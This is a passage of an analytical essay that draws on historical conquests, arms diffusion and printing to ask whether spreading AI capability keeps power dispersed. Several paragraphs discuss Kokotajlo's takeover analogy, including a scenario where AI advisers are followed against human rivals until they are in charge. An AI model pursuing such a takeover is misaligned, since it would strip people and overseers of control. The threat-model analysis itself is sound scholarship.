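Portuguese ships first reached the Indian Ocean by sailing around Africa in 1498. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan the capture of the ports that controlled the ocean's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. They were also as resistant to smallpox and measles as the Portuguese were, and Kokotajlo found no plague or civil war that explained Albuquerque's victories.

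In 1511 Albuquerque took Malacca, a rich port on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, from defenders who outnumbered his force by nearly twenty to one. His soldiers turned back war elephants with pikes, then immediately built a European-style fortress, whose garrison survived a siege in 1568 by a force ten times as large. The Portuguese had better ships and fortifications, local allies, and generations of practice at seizing ports and building forts along the African coast.

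Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best case against explaining the conquests by disease alone, but he achieved much less than Cortés. He wanted ports, and he didn't get all of them. His 1513 attack on Aden, a strategic port near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed. One reader of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* objected that the Portuguese became a minor power among many in India, and achieved little in Japan and less in China.

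The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further, arguing in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states. According to a publisher's summary of Sharman's later book, which Arab News reprinted, Europeans came to command the sea largely because the rulers on land took little interest in it.

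The Portuguese conquest was the only one of the three in which disease played no part, and it gained the least territory. It was still profitable, because the Portuguese could use a few forts to make merchants pay for protection without governing the merchants' homelands. A few companies or states could control AI in a similar way if they held the chips and data centres that everyone else had to use.

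### Australia, from 1788

Australia had no emperor to capture and no capital to besiege, so British settlers took the land piece by piece. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes its people as small, dispersed communities facing a society with stronger technology and organisation. Epidemics killed many Aboriginal people, as they had killed people in the Americas.

Living in dispersed communities did not save Aboriginal Australians from conquest, though they resisted. This suggests that concentrated power was not the main weakness of the Aztecs and Incas. Each Aboriginal community faced settlers who could draw on the resources of an industrialising empire, and there was no common organisation to bring help from distant communities. Modern humans had an advantage similar to the settlers' in Kolodny and Feldman's model of the Neanderthals, because they kept arriving from a larger population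 elsewhere.

The invaders' aims mattered too. The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru lived off tribute and forced labour, so they needed a large population and kept many of its local rulers in place. British settlers mostly wanted the land, and the people living on it were in their way. Drago and Laine fear that AI will make most people as dispensable to the powerful as Aboriginal Australians were to the settlers. Being useful gave people little protection in Spanish America, though, because the forced labour itself killed people and broke up families.

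### Germs, allies or gunpowder

The strongest rival to Kokotajlo's explanation is disease. In Discover's *The Arrow of Disease*, the biologist Jared Diamond cites an estimate that European germs killed 95% of the native population of the Americas. Diamond traces Europe's advantage to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and crops and livestock spread across it more easily, so farming began earlier. The villages, herds and cities that followed bred diseases to which the survivors became resistant. The earlier start also gave people more time to develop metals, ships and writing. Cook (1998), in *Born to die*, puts the case for disease more strongly, describing a conquest achieved "not by the sword, but by deadly disease".

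Hoffman objects that Chinese, Ottoman and Indian invaders would have had the same immunity, so germs can't explain why the conquerors were European. He also argues that the population fell so far partly because of the conquest itself. People fled the fighting, the Spaniards forced men to work far from their families and took women into their own households, and fewer children were born. The 95% estimate covers this whole collapse, so it doesn't measure how weak the empires were when Cortés and Pizarro attacked.

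After Matthew Barnett and others pressed Kokotajlo on the role of disease, he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later read three long histories and withdrew the limit. He cited the Portuguese case and argued that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. Barnett replied that such a society has also lost its chain of command and may hardly function.

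Neither had evidence on how quickly power declines as people die. In Mexico, enough Aztec warriors survived the smallpox to hold out for three months, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But he also relied on the claim that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before the smallpox came, which is doubtful if Townsend is right about the hostage.

The historian Matthew Restall emphasises the role of the Spaniards' allies. According to a summary of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer complained that Restall sometimes attacks myths that few readers still believe. Restall also gives weapons a role. According to the Native American news outlet ICT, he attributes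 the conquest mainly to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

Hoffman accepts that the allies were crucial but concludes that their decision to join is evidence of the power of Spanish technology. The Tlaxcalans and others couldn't take Tenochtitlan alone, and neither could the Spaniards, but Spanish weapons could open a gap in the Aztec lines for thousands of allies to pour through.

An episode from the siege supports this. After the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, many of Cortés's allies left. In his account, which Townsend follows, they came back just after news arrived of another ship carrying gunpowder and crossbows. Cortés had reason to flatter himself, but the sequence is plausible, because people joined the side they expected to win and the new supplies made a Spanish victory look more likely.

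Sharman and Hoffman disagree partly about definitions. Sharman argues that the features of Europe's "military revolution", such as new tactics and powerful states, were missing from the expeditions overseas. Hoffman defines technology as "everything that made victory more likely", including discipline, training and administration, which makes it almost true by definition that better technology wins. Arguing that the more capable side wins is circular in the same way if capability is judged by who won.

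### Rivals who armed each other

Hoffman's more original contribution explains where the European advantage came from. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, models European politics as a tournament, a contest in which rivals make enormous efforts to win a prize. Two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and a tax system. They then choose how many resources to commit, at a political cost of *c*₁ or *c*₂ per unit, where *c*₂ is the higher. Each ruler's chance of winning follows the contest formula with *m* = 1. Both go to war only if

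*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

If two rulers find it equally hard to raise resources, both will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one finds it three times as hard as the other, the prize has to be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost. So well-matched rulers fight, while a ruler with much weaker neighbours often gets the prize unopposed. When two rulers do fight, they spend *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) between them, so spending is highest when the prize is valuable and taxes are easy to raise. Hoffman assumes that armies learn by fighting, so heavy spending on war improves their weapons and tactics.

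Europe met these conditions for centuries. Between 1550 and 1600, its main powers were at war 71% of the time on average. In the 1780s Britain spent 12% of its national income on war and France over 7%. Hoffman calculates that both shares were well over twice China's. War alone wasn't enough, because eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and its armies adopted new weapons quickly, yet most of the innovations came from Europe.

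Europe's conquests complicate the case for spreading AI capability. Power in Europe was spread among several states, and none dominated the others for long. But their rivalry also produced weapons that the rest of the world couldn't match. Europeans ruled or had colonised 35% of the world's land by 1800 and 84% by 1914. A balance of power between a few well-matched AI companies or states might likewise protect them from each other while increasing their lead over everyone else.

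The Spanish conquests succeeded even though the conquerors fought each other. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, and fellow Spaniards murdered Pizarro. These conflicts gave the conquered peoples some chances to resist, but not enough to drive the Spanish out.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that anyone who looks for precedents for takeover will find some. He argued that three such successes from one small corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be luck, and that there were no other large American empires for conquistadors to fail against. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he started writing, but he predicted that there would be a third case, searched for one and found Albuquerque's.

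That was a real prediction, but a search for similar stories finds successes and misses failures. The cases were also not independent, because Pizarro learnt from Cortés. If Cortés had died on the causeway in 1520, Pizarro might have had a worse plan and more cautious backers.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast in 1520, led one of them. In 1528 he took about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four reached Mexico. Others failed against organised opponents, as the Portuguese did when they tried to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola. Tropical diseases kept most Europeans out of Africa until the nineteenth century.

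Narváez's men starved in Florida without finding an empire, so their failure is weak evidence against Kokotajlo on what happens when a small force meets one. It does suggest that any one small group is unlikely to end up ruling millions. But if many groups can try, the chance that at least one succeeds grows, as it does with would-be attackers. More holders of capable AI could mean more rivals to stop a conqueror, but also more attempts at conquest.

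### Whether guns, ships or news would have saved them

Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that weapons don't fully explain the conquest. For diffusion, it matters more whether those warriors could have stopped a later invader like Cortés.

Guns might have helped the Spaniards least. After further reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, though the brigantines may deserve a higher place than he gave them. Many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He thought the Aztecs' best chance of stopping the Spaniards was to master the pike, a long spear that foot soldiers use against cavalry, but they never quite did. Pikes are simple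 to make, so the Aztecs mainly lacked the training to use them.

Ships were much harder to share. Seven ships brought men and supplies to Cortés's side in 1520, and three more came in early 1521. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards but couldn't stop more from coming, and they had no way to attack Spain. Townsend believes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have won. Giving the Aztecs a few ships would not have changed that without the complementary resources of shipyards, navigators and ports.

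News would have been the easiest thing to spread. In 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer saw Aztec treasures on show in Brussels. In 1532, Atahualpa still knew nothing of Moctezuma's fate. A warning might have kept him out of Cajamarca. It might not have saved the empire. The Incas who besieged Cuzco in 1536 had four years' experience of the Spaniards and still failed, although by then the Spaniards were already inside the capital.

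Asia provides the nearest thing to a test of diffusion, because guns, horses, steel, immunity and news of foreigners had all spread there before the Portuguese arrived. The Portuguese won ports and tolls, but no European power conquered a major Asian empire for more than two centuries. Of these cases, this one best supports diffusion, although Asian states' size, wealth and distance from Europe may also have protected them. Asian armies could copy European weapons, but Hoffman finds that they couldn't keep up as those weapons improved, and by the late eighteenth century Europeans were conquering India. Some societies outside Asia acquired the new weapons in time to resist for generations.

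Anyone can copy the weights of an open AI model, whereas the Aztecs could not copy the Spaniards' horses. In this respect AI is more like news than ships. The data centres needed to train the next model are more like ships, because they are hard to copy. Rival developers watch each other closely, so they are unlikely to be as ignorant of one another as Atahualpa was of Pizarro. But an AI system that behaves in a way no one has seen before might surprise them just as badly.

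Disunity among Mexico's peoples probably mattered more than their lack of guns. In July 1520 the surviving Spaniards were wounded, short of supplies and far from the sea, and they lived because Tlaxcala took them in. But unity under one ruler was also dangerous. Pizarro paralysed an empire of millions by seizing Atahualpa. The Maya had no single ruler to seize, and the reader who objected to Kokotajlo's account of the Portuguese thought this made them more resilient. Aboriginal Australians had no single ruler either, but they were still conquered. The safest arrangement would have been many independent centres that could still act together, as the members of a foraging band could.

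It is hard to see how the people of central Mexico could have done this in 1520. For Tlaxcala, uniting against the Spaniards meant helping the empire it had resisted for decades. It sided with the Spaniards instead, and for the rest of the century it kept some autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" while its warriors helped Spain conquer others. Kokotajlo expects an AI takeover to look something like this, with some people following AI advisers against their human rivals until the advisers are in charge. A small company or state that feared its present rivals more than an unfamiliar AI system could likewise side with the AI, even if it had a capable model of its own.

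## What followed when weapons and horses spread

The Aztecs fell before they could master the Spaniards' horses and steel. Elsewhere, people who faced a new weapon survived long enough to acquire it, which took anywhere from a few years to several generations. Their histories are a more direct test of intelligence diffusion than the conquests, because we can see what happened once the weaker side caught up and how many people died before it did.

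### The Musket Wars

Before Europeans arrived, Māori, the Polynesian people of New Zealand, fought one another with clubs and spears. Ngāpuhi, a large tribe in the far north, got muskets first because most visiting ships stopped for food in their harbour, the Bay of Islands. The guns didn't help at first. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle and lost to Ngāti Whātua, a neighbouring tribe that fought with traditional weapons. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, early muskets were so unreliable and slow to reload that trained warriors with clubs were more effective.

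Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets, which cost about ten large pigs each, and from 1818 they raided tribes far to the south. They needed few guns. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) describes a force of 800 men with only 35 muskets. In a raid the following year, Ngāpuhi had four muskets, and their marksmen shot the defenders who climbed the towers of a fort to throw stones. The people inside had never seen a gun, and one of the raiders recalled that the defenders took the noise and smoke for the work of a god and hardly resisted.

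Ngāpuhi made their captives grow food, traded the food for muskets and used the muskets to take more captives. European visitors estimated that there were 500 muskets in the Bay of Islands in 1820 and between 1,000 and 2,000 a year later. The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika had brought back about 300 of these from a voyage to England and Sydney.

Even a large lead in guns didn't guarantee victory. At Tāmaki, now part of Auckland, Ngāpuhi had about 1,000 guns in 1821 and their opponents, Ngāti Paoa, had about 100. Ngāti Paoa charged to close quarters, where muskets were of little use, and drove Ngāpuhi back. Bentley credits Hongi Hika's eventual victory to a traditional wedge formation, which split the defenders and sheltered his musketeers between shots. In Waikato, farther south, gunfire terrified the people in a crowded fort. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a bridge collapsed under them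 as they fled, and many died in the crush.

NZHistory's *Muskets* estimates that 20,000 Māori were killed between 1818 and the early 1830s, when the whole population was perhaps 100,000. The victors enslaved thousands more or drove them from their land.

Ngāpuhi's dominance ended in about 1825. Other tribes had begun to trade flax, timber and pigs for muskets, and they rebuilt their forts to withstand gunfire. European traders would sell to anyone, sometimes to both sides in the same siege. In 1831 a missionary reported that in Tauranga, on the east coast, each boy had two or three guns and each man had ten. He had not heard of these people attacking anyone since they got the guns. *War, migration, and change*, an account by New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, dates "uneasy truces" between the tribes to around 1830, when almost all of them had muskets.

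Fighting eased while guns were still becoming more common. In *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, Hepburn-Roper (2022) found from shipping records that traders sent more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s, the decade in which large battles became rare. Advocates of diffusion would predict this, but there are other possible explanations. War and European diseases had exhausted the tribes, and missionaries were urging peace.

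Historians also disagree about what caused the wars. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* summarises the historian Angela Ballara's argument that they arose from custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets, which only made them deadlier. If Ballara is right, some of the fighting may have stopped because tribes had settled those grievances. Potatoes, another European import, also mattered because they fed war parties on long campaigns.

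The truces did not protect the Moriori, who could not shoot back, which suggests that deterrence played some part in keeping the peace. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and had given up war centuries earlier. In 1835 two tribes that stronger rivals had driven from their homelands sailed there with guns. They killed many Moriori and enslaved the rest. Disease added to the deaths, and the Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to about 100 by 1862.

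The dangerous period of unequal access to muskets in New Zealand lasted about twelve years, much longer than the recent lag between closed and open-weight AI models. But four muskets were enough to take a fort whose defenders had none, so a short lag is reassuring only if an attacker would need longer than that to exploit the advantage.

Guns later helped Māori resist British armies in the 1840s and 1860s. But settlers gained more from the Musket Wars than any tribe did, because refugees had left large areas almost empty.

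### Horses on the Plains

On the North American Plains, wars continued long after every tribe had horses. Spanish colonists brought horses to New Mexico and tried to stop Native people from acquiring them, but Apaches were skilled riders by the 1650s. The horse trade grew after the Pueblo people expelled the Spanish in 1680 and took their herds. Bunk's *Horse Nations* reports on research suggesting that some tribes started riding even earlier, well before historians had thought.

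On the southern Plains, Apaches used their horses to destroy the Jumanos, a trading people, killing some bands and absorbing others. Comanches then arrived from the mountains and did much the same to the Apaches. By the 1710s the Comanches had enough horses to invade, and by the early 1760s they had driven almost all the Apaches to the edges of the region. Both sides had horses, but horses helped the Comanches more, because the Apaches also farmed and had to defend their gardens against raiders who could strike and disappear.

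Horses reached the far north by the 1750s, but many died there in winter. A family needed about six horses to live as mounted nomads. Most northern families had between one and five, while the average Comanche family had 35. Building a herd from a few horses also took grass and mild winters, which traders could not supply.

Guns offset the advantage of horses for a while. The Shoshones got horses before their northern neighbours, the Blackfeet, and pushed into Blackfoot hunting grounds. The Blackfeet then bought guns through the Canadian fur trade, and by the 1770s the Shoshones were in retreat. But the northern tribes never had enough horses, and they raided each other for more than half a century to get them. Some observers estimated that women made up 65–75% of many northern societies because so many men had died fighting.

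Horses also increased inequality within tribes. Rich Blackfeet lent horses to poor hunters and took between half and all of the buffalo robes in return. Drago and Laine fear a similar effect when people start with the same AI tools but different amounts of capital.

The peoples who gained the most from horses were not always the first to ride them. Hämäläinen (2021), in *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads*, ranks the Comanches and the Lakotas as the most notable of the powerful mounted societies that arose in the American grasslands. The Lakotas had few horses in the mid-eighteenth century and could not get past the farming villages on the Missouri River. They acquired enough horses in the 1780s, when smallpox was killing far more of the villagers than of the Lakotas, and by 1850 they dominated the northern Plains.

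Some rivals did make peace. In 1840, four southern tribes, including the Comanches, agreed to share land they had fought over. But by then their huge horse herds were competing for grass and water with the bison they hunted. Hunger and disease cut the Comanche population from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s, before the United States Army made its main attack. The Lakotas kept smaller herds and held out longer, defeating the army in 1868 and 1876.

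### Guns and the slave trade

In West Africa, a state that wanted guns for its defence often had to sell people to get them. European traders brought about 20,000 guns a year to the coast in the 1680s and about 200,000 a year in the 1780s, according to an estimate cited in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017). In 1974 the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the result as an arms race. A state without guns was in danger, and slaves were the only thing it could sell that Europeans wanted in large numbers. When it raided its neighbours for captives to sell, they needed guns too.

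Other scholars doubt that guns drove the slave trade. The historian John Thornton thinks African rulers bought them mainly because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. Osei Bonsu, king of Asante, told a British visitor that he never went to war just to catch slaves, but that if he killed an insolent king, the dead man's people became his.

Whatley tested the idea on British trade records from 1699 to 1807. They list gunpowder but not guns, so gunpowder serves as the measure of both. Exports of gunpowder to Africa and purchases of slaves rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but this proves little because any two growing trades would be correlated. Whatley therefore estimated the long-run relationship between gunpowder, slaves and the total value of goods traded, then looked at what followed when gunpowder rose above its usual level. In simplified form,

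change in ln *S* the next year = *α*(ln *G* − ln *G*\*) + the effects of earlier changes

*S* is the number of slaves sold, *G* is the amount of gunpowder imported and *G*\* is the amount the long-run relationship predicts. Whatley's preferred estimate of *α* is about 0.15, so if gunpowder imports were 10% above the predicted amount, slave sales grew by about 1.5% more the next year. Higher slave sales in turn increased gunpowder imports for two or three years, completing the cycle.

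The estimate is shaky. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), and it gives extra weight to gunpowder in years when British traders dominated the ports they used. Without that weighting, it is smaller and far from significant. Whatley also repeated the test with 17 other goods. Four of them, including glass and textiles, gave significant results, although one, wrought iron, may have included guns.

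Better evidence comes from the ends of European wars, when British factories could make gunpowder cheaply for Africa. Those wars ended for reasons unrelated to African politics, and the extra gunpowder again preceded higher slave sales. But spare factory capacity only weakly predicted gunpowder exports. Whatley writes that a 1% rise in gunpowder increased slave sales by 50% over five years, which must be a slip, since the other estimates imply about 0.5%. Together, the results make it likely that guns helped the slave trade grow, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

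States that raided for slaves gained from the arms race, as did African and European merchants. People lost out if their communities could not buy guns or would not sell captives to pay for them. The race went on for more than a century without the kind of truce that Māori reached in about twelve years. One likely reason is that Māori could pay for muskets with flax and timber and had no overseas market for their captives. In West Africa, buyers paid with captives, so each new buyer made the neighbours less safe.

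African states also depended on a steady supply of gunpowder. Britain alone sent 47 million pounds of it in the second half of the eighteenth century, according to the Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*. When Parliament banned private exports in 1756, loaded slave ships sat in the Thames until merchants won an exemption. A state with thousands of muskets could lose much of its strength through a decision in London. People who rely on a closed AI model or rented hardware are similarly vulnerable to a supplier's decisions.

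### Japan after 1853

Japan caught up much faster and was not conquered in the meantime. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, had nothing to match them and signed a treaty the next year. Later treaties exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited the taxes Japan could charge on imports.

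The shogunate's domestic rivals were the first people in Japan to use Western weapons decisively. Chōshū and Satsuma, two large domains in the south-west, fought Western ships in 1863 and 1864, lost, and then started buying Western arms. In 1865 Chōshū bought about 7,000 rifles through Satsuma because the shogunate was trying to cut off its supply. In 1866 Chōshū's army, which included commoners, drove back a much larger shogunate force. In 1868 the two domains and their allies overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The civil war of 1868–69 killed about 8,000 people, a small number for a country of more than 30 million.

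The spread of rifles had broken the shogunate's control, but the winners soon concentrated power again. They abolished the domains in 1871, including their own, and began conscripting commoners in 1873. The samurai, the hereditary warriors who had led the revolution, lost their privileges. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the new conscript army defeated them.

Japan then treated its neighbours as Perry had treated it. In 1876, 23 years after his arrival, it used warships to force a similar treaty on Korea, and in 1910 it annexed the country. Japan did not regain full control of its import taxes until 1911. The spread of weapons protected Japan from domination, but it reached Korea later, which left Koreans exposed to Japan in the meantime.

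Japan also had advantages that the Moriori and many African communities lacked. It had a large population, skilled metalworkers, many literate people and officials who could collect taxes. The Western powers mostly wanted trade, and the American Civil War distracted the United States for four years. So Japan's success doesn't mean that any country with access to a new weapon can catch up in a generation.

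### Whether armed people restrained their rulers

Japan's rulers had armed the common people but gave them little say in government. In the first national election, in 1890, about 1% of the population could vote. Many people have expected instead that a government has to listen to the people who hold its weapons.

George Orwell made the best-known version of this argument in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He wrote that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He considered tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical and rifles, muskets and longbows democratic. He thought cheap muskets had made the American and French revolutions possible, and he feared that atomic bombs would leave two or three giant states that nobody could conquer or overthrow.

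Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is "no answer to it". He gave examples but no test, and muskets fit his rule poorly outside Europe and North America. They were cheap to make, yet they helped Hongi Hika and West African slave raiders dominate others. A musket that a British visitor valued at less than ten shillings cost a Māori buyer ten pigs, so for years only some tribes could afford many.

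AI doesn't fit neatly on either side of Orwell's rule, because an open-weight model is almost free to copy but a frontier model costs more to train than a battleship did to build.

In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015), the economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson studied the longbow, Orwell's own example. Their work suggests that Orwell may have reversed cause and effect. Longbows helped the English defeat the French at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415. The bow was cheap, and an archer could shoot several arrows while a crossbowman reloaded. Allen and Leeson asked why France and Scotland still kept relying on the crossbow.

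Their answer is that the longbow was dangerous to the ruler who adopted it. Archers needed years of practice, so a king who wanted enough of them had to train a large part of the population. A rebellious noble could then recruit an army of skilled archers. A king could hire a few crossbowmen instead and keep everyone else untrained.

Suppose the longbow cuts a king's risk of losing his throne to foreigners from 10% to 4% but raises his risk of losing it to rebels by half. For a secure king, the risk from rebels rises from 4% to 6%, but his total risk falls from about 14% to 10%, so he should adopt the longbow. For an insecure king, the risk from rebels rises from 20% to 30% and his total risk grows from about 30% to 34%, so he should not adopt it.

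Allen and Leeson compared the politics of the three countries and concluded that only English rulers were secure enough to take the risk. In 1363 Edward III ordered able-bodied men to practise archery on holidays. In France, the chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins recorded that Charles VI also encouraged archery, but that the court restricted it because it feared the archers together would be stronger than the princes and nobles.

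With only three countries, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as England's older tradition of archery. English kings weren't very secure either, since rebels deposed Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399. Armed commoners sometimes restrained the government. In 1381 rebels angry about a poll tax occupied London and killed two of the king's chief ministers. The government withdrew its promises to the rebels and executed their leaders, but Parliament didn't try another poll tax to pay for the French war.

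Still, the study gives reason to doubt that armed, free societies were free because of their weapons. Rulers who let their subjects have weapons may already have had less to fear from them. A government might likewise tolerate open-weight models only until they begin to threaten it.

Cheap weapons also did less to create mass armies than Orwell's argument implies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew much larger after railways let governments move and feed huge numbers of soldiers. The French Revolution, which many historians treat as the start of the mass army, made little lasting difference to the share of their population that states mobilised. In the late twentieth century, states began to use accurate long-range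 weapons, and armies shrank.

Ordinary soldiers became most valuable to the state because of railways, an expensive technology that governments could control. Their value gave soldiers some bargaining power. In separate work, Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. People argued that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should at least give up their money.

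Mass armies didn't reliably produce freedom, though. Soldiers in Petrograd helped bring down the Russian tsar in 1917, but the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany later conscripted millions without becoming answerable to them. A soldier with a rifle is subject to officers, military police and the threat of execution, while a forager with a bow could decide for himself when to use it.

An army's size is only a rough guide to how much power its soldiers have. But if states needed ordinary people less after precise weapons arrived, AI that replaces soldiers as well as workers could continue that trend. Drago and Laine's argument about staying useful to the powerful would then apply to war as much as to the economy.

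### Larger states and failed alliances

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has compared hundreds of societies over thousands of years. He wanted to find out what usually happens when a military technology spreads, which a handful of cases can't show. In a 2009 paper he counted more than sixty empires that controlled at least a million square kilometres before 1800. Over 90% arose in or beside the belt of dry land that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Nomads there had horses or camels and raided neighbouring farmers. Turchin argued that farmers formed larger states to defend themselves, and that nomads then formed larger alliances to keep raiding them.

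In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Turchin and three colleagues turned a related idea into a simulation. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares and placed a small independent society in each square where people farmed. War became more intense as military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread outwards from the steppe, the grassland where people first rode horses. Societies with institutions that let large groups cooperate tended to conquer those without them, so those institutions spread too.

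The researchers compared the results with maps of actual large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when these states appeared, compared with 16% for a version without the spread of military technology.

In 2022 Turchin and a larger team compared 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex states, using Seshat, a database on the features of past societies. More productive farming and new military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry, predicted that growth best.

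These results count against the hope that a widely held technology will keep power widely held. Neither iron nor horses stayed a monopoly for long, because iron is common and smiths in many places learned to work it, while horses bred wherever there was enough pasture. Yet states grew larger after both spread. When everyone has the same weapon, victory can depend on soldiers, food and organisation, and larger states have the advantage in all three.

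The evidence has limits. A simulation can fit the maps well for the wrong reasons, because land near the steppe differed from other land in many ways. Records for ancient societies are patchy, so researchers fill the gaps with judgement. A larger state is not always more dominant, since two big empires can limit each other's power.

Many scholars of international relations expect states to combine against any one of them that threatens to become too powerful. Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, so William Wohlforth and eight colleagues looked at how often it happened in eight other groups of states, covering more than 2,000 years, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). These groups included ancient Assyria and its neighbours, the rivals of Rome and the warring states of ancient China.

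They found no general tendency towards balance. Rivals sometimes joined forces, but dominant powers arose repeatedly. Each state hoped that others would take on the burden of resisting, or was unsure which neighbour was the real danger. Some could see what made the rising state strong but could not copy it, because the reforms needed would have hurt their own ruling groups.

China is the clearest example. Its states had fought each other for centuries with much the same weapons. Qin, in the west, reformed its government to tax and conscript more of its people. Its rivals formed several alliances, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the six remaining major states one after another. Taking on rivals one at a time was also the leader's best strategy in the earlier example with nine rivals, when decisiveness was high.

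Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the researchers chose them partly because good specialists were available to study them. But they do show that Europe's long balance was not the norm everywhere. Where no single power took over, it was often because conquerors could not govern distant territory or because new states joined the contest from outside. AI could make distant territory easier to govern by doing work that once required thousands of loyal officials.

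## Studies of printing, industrial technology and the internet

Most people use AI to find information, write and make things, so it resembles printing presses and telephones more than muskets. Researchers have also measured the effects of tools like presses and telephones across hundreds of towns and regions, so the evidence depends less on a few dramatic cases.

### Printing and the growth of cities

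Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, measured these cities' gains by population. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press before 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without one. They had grown no faster than the others in the century before.

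Printers might still have picked cities that were about to prosper. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. The precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony used to cast type was a trade secret, and most of those who knew it had learnt it from Gutenberg or his former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. When Dittmar counted only the differences in printing that distance from Mainz could explain, the estimated advantage rose to 78 percentage points. Distance from Paris, London, Venice and two other cities gave no clear result, as expected if Mainz mattered because of printing.

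The larger estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from an advantage of about 1% to more than 200%. Population growth is also only a rough sign of wealth, and some newcomers may have come from other towns, which then grew less.

Port cities gained most of the benefit from printing. In cities without a port, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Printers sold commercial arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping guides, and Dittmar argues that merchants with access to cheap shipping could profit most from them. Only 45 of the cities in this comparison were ports, but the result fits the idea that a tool for sharing knowledge needs complementary resources.

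Books were also expensive to move. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so much of the benefit stayed near the press. AI models cost almost nothing to copy, so their benefits should spread more easily. But printing also had a gap between using the technology and building it. Nobody is known to have published instructions for casting type until 1540, about 90 years after Gutenberg started, and a set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages.

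### Luther, Kramer and the people who stood in their way

Printing also helped end the Catholic Church's dominance in much of Europe. Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517, and within three years his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. Many Reformation pamphlets were about eight pages long, cheap, easy to hide and written to be read aloud to people who couldn't read.

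In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) compared cities in western and central Europe, again using distance from Mainz to separate the effect of printing from other causes. A city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. Rubin thinks the effect shrank because more cities acquired presses and because politics and the Catholic response to the Reformation became more important.

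These estimates depend heavily on using distance from Mainz. Without it, Rubin found no clear effect in 1530 and effects of only 9 points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. Rubin's explanation is that the Church was one of the printers' best early customers, so presses often went to cities where it was strong and conversion was less likely. That is plausible, but the larger figures are wrong if being close to Mainz affected a city's religion in some other way. Dittmar's estimate of 78 points has the same weakness, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

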